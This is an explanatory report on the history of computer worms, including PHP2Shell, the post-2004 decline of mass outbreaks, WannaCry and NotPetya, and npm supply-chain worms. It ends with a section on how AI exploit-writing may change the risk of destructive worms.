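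The flaws were more than ten years old. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found the bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif built working attacks with some help from AI. Calif told the foundation, which spent months arranging for large hosting companies to get the fixes before the public release.

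One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to a company statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). This was four days before the patch, so the patch gap, by the measure used for the worms, was minus four days. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. More attempts followed in the twelve hours before the release, apparently from several groups, though Amazon could not tell whether they would have worked on real servers.

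Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, wrote that mass activity began shortly after the release, while Whittaker wrote that the expected wave of mass break-ins did not come. Both accounts fit the figures in GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). By 28 October the company's sensors had recorded about 209,000 attempts from 414 addresses, but only two had succeeded, both from the same address a week after the patch. Another researcher's decoy had recorded a success a few days earlier.

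Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had taken over 24 firewalls. Researchers quoted by Tsai counted 25 servers, apparently in the same campaign, and said the attackers had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to gain full control. At its peak, Code Red infected about 80 times that many machines every minute.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction by the security field. The small number of break-ins does not prove an overreaction. Whittaker credits the secrecy before the release, which largely held, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. According to one explanation Tsai quotes, the attack depended on the order in which a server handled requests, and other visitors to a busy site kept disturbing that order. A more reliable attack on the same day would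 have found many servers still unpatched.

The people installing the patch faced much the same difficulties as in 2003. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had been installed. Some took their websites offline in the meantime. Others tried temporary changes to their settings, but a PHP developer warned that only the patch would protect them. Hosting companies did the most to speed up repair. DreamHost, for example, reported within about a day that it had applied the updates across its whole network, which protected customers who had done nothing.

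Many other servers had no such help. The day before the release, Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) counted 4.4 million PHP services on the internet. About 79 percent of those whose version it could identify ran versions that PHP no longer supported. Not all of these were necessarily vulnerable, but their owners could expect no official patch and would have to upgrade or rely on someone else's fix.

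## Why mass outbreaks became rare after 2005

Worms that infect hundreds of thousands of computers became much rarer after 2004. The main list of costly cyberattacks contains 13 worms from 1998 to 2004 and only four from the next 19 years. Better mail filtering probably explains much of the drop, because most of the early worms on the list spread by email. Scanning worms declined too, but so many defenses improved at about the same time that their separate effects are hard to measure.

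### What the list of attacks shows

The list is Johansmeyer's dataset of attacks up to 2023, which Halstead and Righetti used to study how often major worms occur. Sorting its 17 worms by their descriptions of how each one spread gives this count:

| How the worm spread | 1998–2004 | 2005–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By email only | 9 | 1 |
| Over networks, with or without email | 4 | 3 |

Mass outbreaks of email worms fell from more than one a year to one in 19 years, or about 24-fold. The rate for network worms fell less than fourfold, and two of the three later outbreaks, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, used the same leaked tools.

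The rule that an attack must affect a "significant" number of companies leaves room for judgment. More than 25 victims would definitely count, and more than 10 probably would. The $800 million threshold depends on published estimates, many of which came from consulting firms. If those firms lost interest in worms after 2004, the list would shrink even if there were just as many worms.

That is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Halstead and Righetti found separate infection counts for most of the worms, including about 7 million for Klez and 2.3 million for SirCam, both from 2001. These counts are rough, but frequent outbreaks on that scale would have been hard to miss after 2009. Adding Blaster, Welchia and Witty, which the list omits, would make the decline in network worms steeper.

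### Mail filtering

Filters can stop an email worm without catching every message, because the worm dies out once each victim causes fewer than one new infection on average. If each victim would otherwise infect five others, a filter that removes 90 percent of the messages cuts that to an average of 0.5.

Microsoft introduced a new mail filter in 2003 and said that by 2004 it was removing more than 90 percent of spam. Google has since claimed more than 99.9 percent for its filters. Both figures are for spam, and a new worm can be harder to recognize. But a filter can block a worm without recognizing it by rejecting every attachment of a risky type, such as the scripts that ILOVEYOU used.

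Email filtering is the easiest cause to separate from the others. Firewalls and home routers do not block an attachment that a user opens, and most email worms did not need an unpatched flaw, so patching would not have stopped them. These defenses therefore cannot explain why email worms nearly disappeared. The decline was gradual, since MyDoom spread in January 2004 and the Storm Worm of 2007 still infected somewhere between 1 million and 50 million machines.

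### Patches, firewalls and routers

In 2003 Microsoft began releasing most patches on a fixed monthly schedule, explicitly in response to worms. Administrators could then plan their testing, but the schedule did not ensure that patches were installed, and attackers also knew when to start studying them.

Automatic updates helped make mass outbreaks rare. Halstead and Righetti cite figures showing that a 2004 change to Windows XP's default settings raised the share of up-to-date users from 5 to 90 percent. That is hard to reconcile with Qualys's estimate that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker patch almost three months after its release. Qualys may have counted more business computers, and businesses often test patches before installing them.

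Patching even 90 percent of vulnerable machines would have slowed a scanning worm but not stopped it. The contact rate K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so patching nine in ten makes the doubling time ten times as long. Blaster's doubling time would have risen from nine minutes to 90, and the worm would have had a tenth as many machines to infect. It would still have spread until people cleaned up infected machines faster than it infected new ones.

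Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, also released in 2004, turned the firewall on by default. Blaster and Sasser had attacked Windows services that waited for connections from other computers. The firewall blocked connections that the user's computer had not requested, so it could protect a machine that lacked the patch. A year later Microsoft was finding few copies of Blaster on computers with the service pack, but the service pack also included the patch for Blaster's flaw, so this evidence doesn't show how much the firewall helped. Conficker could later still spread between office computers that shared files, because they had to accept connections from one another.

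Home routers had a similar effect, though most people bought them to share an internet connection. A router gives the computers behind it private addresses that outsiders cannot reach directly, so a random probe stops at the router, which normally discards it. This protects a home computer from scans but not from email, infected websites or another infected machine in the house. Households bought routers gradually over many years, so infections cannot be compared before and after a single date.

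A patch, a firewall and a router can each stop the same probe from infecting a computer, so when a computer with all three stays uninfected, researchers cannot tell which one was necessary.

### Memory protections

The buffer overflows behind many of these worms let an attacker put instructions in memory meant for data. Later systems can mark such memory so that the processor will not run anything in it. They can also load programs at unpredictable addresses, which makes it harder for an attacker to find what to overwrite. Finally, they can confine a program so that an attacker who takes it over does not control the whole computer.

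The rising price of exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, is some evidence that attacks became harder. One broker's highest advertised price rose from $3 million in 2019 to at least $7 million by 2026, though this may be partly because breaking into computers had become more profitable. Halstead and Righetti also cite a Google report suggesting that an attacker would now need three or four exploits to do what one could do in 2017.

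Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 user infected by WannaCry and partly credited such memory protections. But Windows 10 also installed updates automatically, and Microsoft had patched the flaw two months before the worm appeared. The memory protections may have helped, but the absence of infections does not show how much.

### Arrests and quieter crime

Police caught the people who wrote Melissa and Sasser, but most of those who wrote the large scanning worms escaped. The busiest year on the list was 2003, after the convictions of Morris and Melissa's author, so those cases evidently did not deter everyone. Sasser's author was arrested in May 2004, just before the decline, but the new service pack also came out just before it, so the timing does not show that the arrest caused the decline.

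Deterring individuals is difficult because there are so many of them. Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that at least one hobbyist hacker would release a data-destroying worm within a year if able to. The median answer was 90 percent among experts and 99 percent among superforecasters. Respondents thought there were about a million such hackers, so even a threat that deterred nearly all of them could leave a few willing.

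Organized criminals have more to lose from attention. Conficker's owners never used their botnet for a major attack, reportedly because it had attracted too much attention. Conspicuous worms also earned little. WannaCry's payment addresses received about $250,000, while North Korea, which the United States blames for that worm, stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack. The comparison exaggerates the difference because WannaCry's faulty payment system reduced its income, but targeted theft has clearly paid better.

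This change in motive could have reduced both email and network worms, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the technical causes. The list may also leave out large infections, because criminals who keep a botnet quiet may infect many computers without anyone publishing a large damage estimate. The evidence for a decline in mass outbreaks is therefore stronger than the evidence for any decline in infections.

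### WannaCry and NotPetya

If worms became rare because better defenses had made powerful exploits scarce, a sudden supply of exploits should have brought worms back. A rough test of this came in 2017. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had secretly used an exploit called EternalBlue for at least five years. It attacked the part of Windows that shares files and gave the attacker full control of a machine without any action by the user. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and other NSA tools.

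| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry tried addresses on the local network and at random across the internet. It encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. Before encrypting anything, it checked whether a certain nonsensical web address worked, and stopped if it did. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the address about seven hours into the outbreak, which prevented most further damage. By then the worm had infected about 230,000 machines.

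NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russia, entered Ukrainian companies through a compromised accounting program and then spread inside their networks. It also took passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could reach patched computers. The worm displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could recover the files. It spread abroad through companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping firm Maersk. Halstead and Righetti put the total at about 670,000 machines, based mostly on one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine.

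WannaCry caused an estimated $1 billion in damage, with a range up to $4 billion, and NotPetya about $10 billion. For NotPetya, Crosignani and colleagues added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies and estimated another $7.3 billion in losses at their customers. Their total leaves out Ukrainian victims but includes lost sales that competitors may have gained. A cruder calculation from a Ukrainian minister's estimate gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. The WannaCry figure is extrapolated from the costs of English hospitals and is much less certain.

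The NotPetya estimate comes to about $17,000 per machine. The insurer Lloyd's assumed roughly $2,600 per machine in its scenarios for a worldwide ransomware worm. At that rate, NotPetya would have cost $1.7 billion and WannaCry $600 million. NotPetya may have cost more per machine because it stopped large companies from operating, but the difference shows how uncertain both totals are.

### Were good exploits the scarce ingredient?

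Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to a destructive worm is the need for what they call an elite exploit. It must work remotely without any action by the user, give administrator control of the machine and affect software on more than 10 million systems. The timing in 2017 supports their argument. The two worms that year appeared within 11 weeks of the leak, and the list has no others between 2009 and 2023. Both groups of attackers had started work before the exploits became public, but an early version of WannaCry, found in February, could not spread by itself.

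The same events also show that an exploit alone was not enough. Anyone could download the leaked tools, yet only state hackers turned them into highly damaging worms. A third worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the tools but carried no destructive payload, and its author soon shut it down. Other hackers may have lacked the skill, since even North Korea's hackers left serious errors in WannaCry, or they may have run out of time before most owners installed the patch.

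Alternatively, Russia, and perhaps North Korea, may already have had exploits of similar quality but preferred to save them for spying. Using an exploit in a worm reveals it to everybody, while the leaked ones had already lost most of their value for espionage. If so, the shortage was of exploits that a state was willing to give up. Both worms also depended on a single leak, so they are closer to one test of the theory than two.

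The theory explains little about the earlier decline. By Halstead and Righetti's own classification, only five of the 17 worms used an elite exploit: Nimda, Sasser, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya. Slammer's exploit did not qualify because the software it attacked was too uncommon. A shortage of elite exploits may help explain why major network worms became rare, but it cannot explain the decline of email worms, which needed a user to open something.

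### Worms in package repositories

Since 2025, worms have returned in a form that mail filters and firewalls do little to stop. Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made components, called packages, from public repositories such as npm, the largest for JavaScript. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, a September 2025 alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported that a worm called Shai-Hulud had compromised more than 500 packages.

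The worm searched infected computers for login credentials, including those for cloud services and for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It then logged in to npm as the developer and added itself to other packages, according to NCSC's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), an alert from New Zealand's cybersecurity center. Developers who installed those packages could then be infected too. Like the Morris worm, it exploited trust between people who worked together, but it did not need a buffer overflow. Updating quickly had protected people against Conficker, but it could expose developers to this worm, because a new version of a package might contain it.

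A second wave in November compromised almost 500 packages, according to NCSC's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, describes the new version as destructive and says it stole credentials while a package was installing.

The attacks continued in 2026. In August a related worm, ChainDrop, spread from the compromised GitHub accounts of maintainers of popular packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300 on the same day. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in September the security firm Aikido found a known version of Shai-Hulud in four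 new package releases after a gap of 111 days. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described such worms as ordinary.

These package worms are certainly frequent, but their outbreaks are hard to compare in size with earlier ones. The two billion monthly installs measure how popular ChainDrop's packages normally were, not how many computers it infected. One package may reach thousands of machines or none before somebody removes it. A worm of this kind also needs credentials for publishing packages, which most computer users do not have. So these worms show that self-spreading attacks are still practical, but not that outbreaks on the scale of Blaster or Conficker have returned.

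### AI and the supply of exploits

If exploits are scarce because few people can write them, AI that writes them could make destructive worms more common. Halstead and Righetti tested this idea in a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts answered. In a second round that ended in January 2026, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts answered.

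The first round asked people to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. The AI model would be free to download and have no safeguards. Respondents then estimated the risk from data-destroying worms in 2026:

| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, with such AI | 41% | 15% |
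| Increase over a world without further AI progress | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected yearly damage without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected yearly damage with such AI | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The increases are more informative than the dollar amounts. Averaged over the years since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya together cost less than $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti consider the respondents' starting figures implausibly high. They also warn that they chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Most of the questions concerned an imaginary situation, so nobody can check the answers against real events.

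The forecasts of when AI would reach this level now look too late. The median expert expected it in 2031 or 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both years for each group). In April 2026, after the survey had closed, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, an AI model far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. An earlier model had produced two working exploits for a set of flaws in Firefox after several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Mythos also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

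None of the exploits that Anthropic described met all the conditions for an elite exploit, and the company at first gave Mythos only to selected defenders. Halstead and Righetti therefore concluded that AI had not yet reached the level in their survey, but they could not rule out that a freely available model of similar ability would reach it. Researchers are also considering worms that could use AI to change themselves as they spread, which might make them harder to filter. The survey did not cover such worms.

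The speed of exploit writing matters because a patch protects a computer only once the owner installs it. Owners had roughly a month to install the relevant patches before Code Red, Blaster and Conficker appeared. If an attacker has a working exploit on the day a patch is released, anyone who installs the patch a month later is exposed for the whole month. WannaCry and NotPetya caused enormous damage through flaws that already had patches, so AI would not have to find unknown flaws to make worms more dangerous.

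But defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws. In two weeks in early 2026, an Anthropic model found 22 flaws in Firefox. Fourteen of them were serious, equal to about a fifth of the serious Firefox flaws fixed in the previous year. If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, each repair removes an opportunity for attack. Software makers also have an advantage because they can search a program before they release it, when no attacker has a copy.

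Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to benefit first, for between two weeks and three months after a more capable model comes out, because AI speeds up writing patches more than installing them. They think defenders could start to gain after 6 to 12 months, as AI-checked software replaces older versions, but they are uncertain about the long-term balance. In the survey, the median respondents thought that giving selected defenders a four-month head start would lower the risk, though several doubted that four months was enough.

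The length of the dangerous period depends largely on automatic updates. According to Microsoft, about 80 percent of the servers exposed to a serious flaw in its Exchange mail software in 2021 had the patch within ten days. Attackers were already using that flaw, so owners had an unusually strong reason to hurry. Faster repairs would not help computers whose owners never update them.
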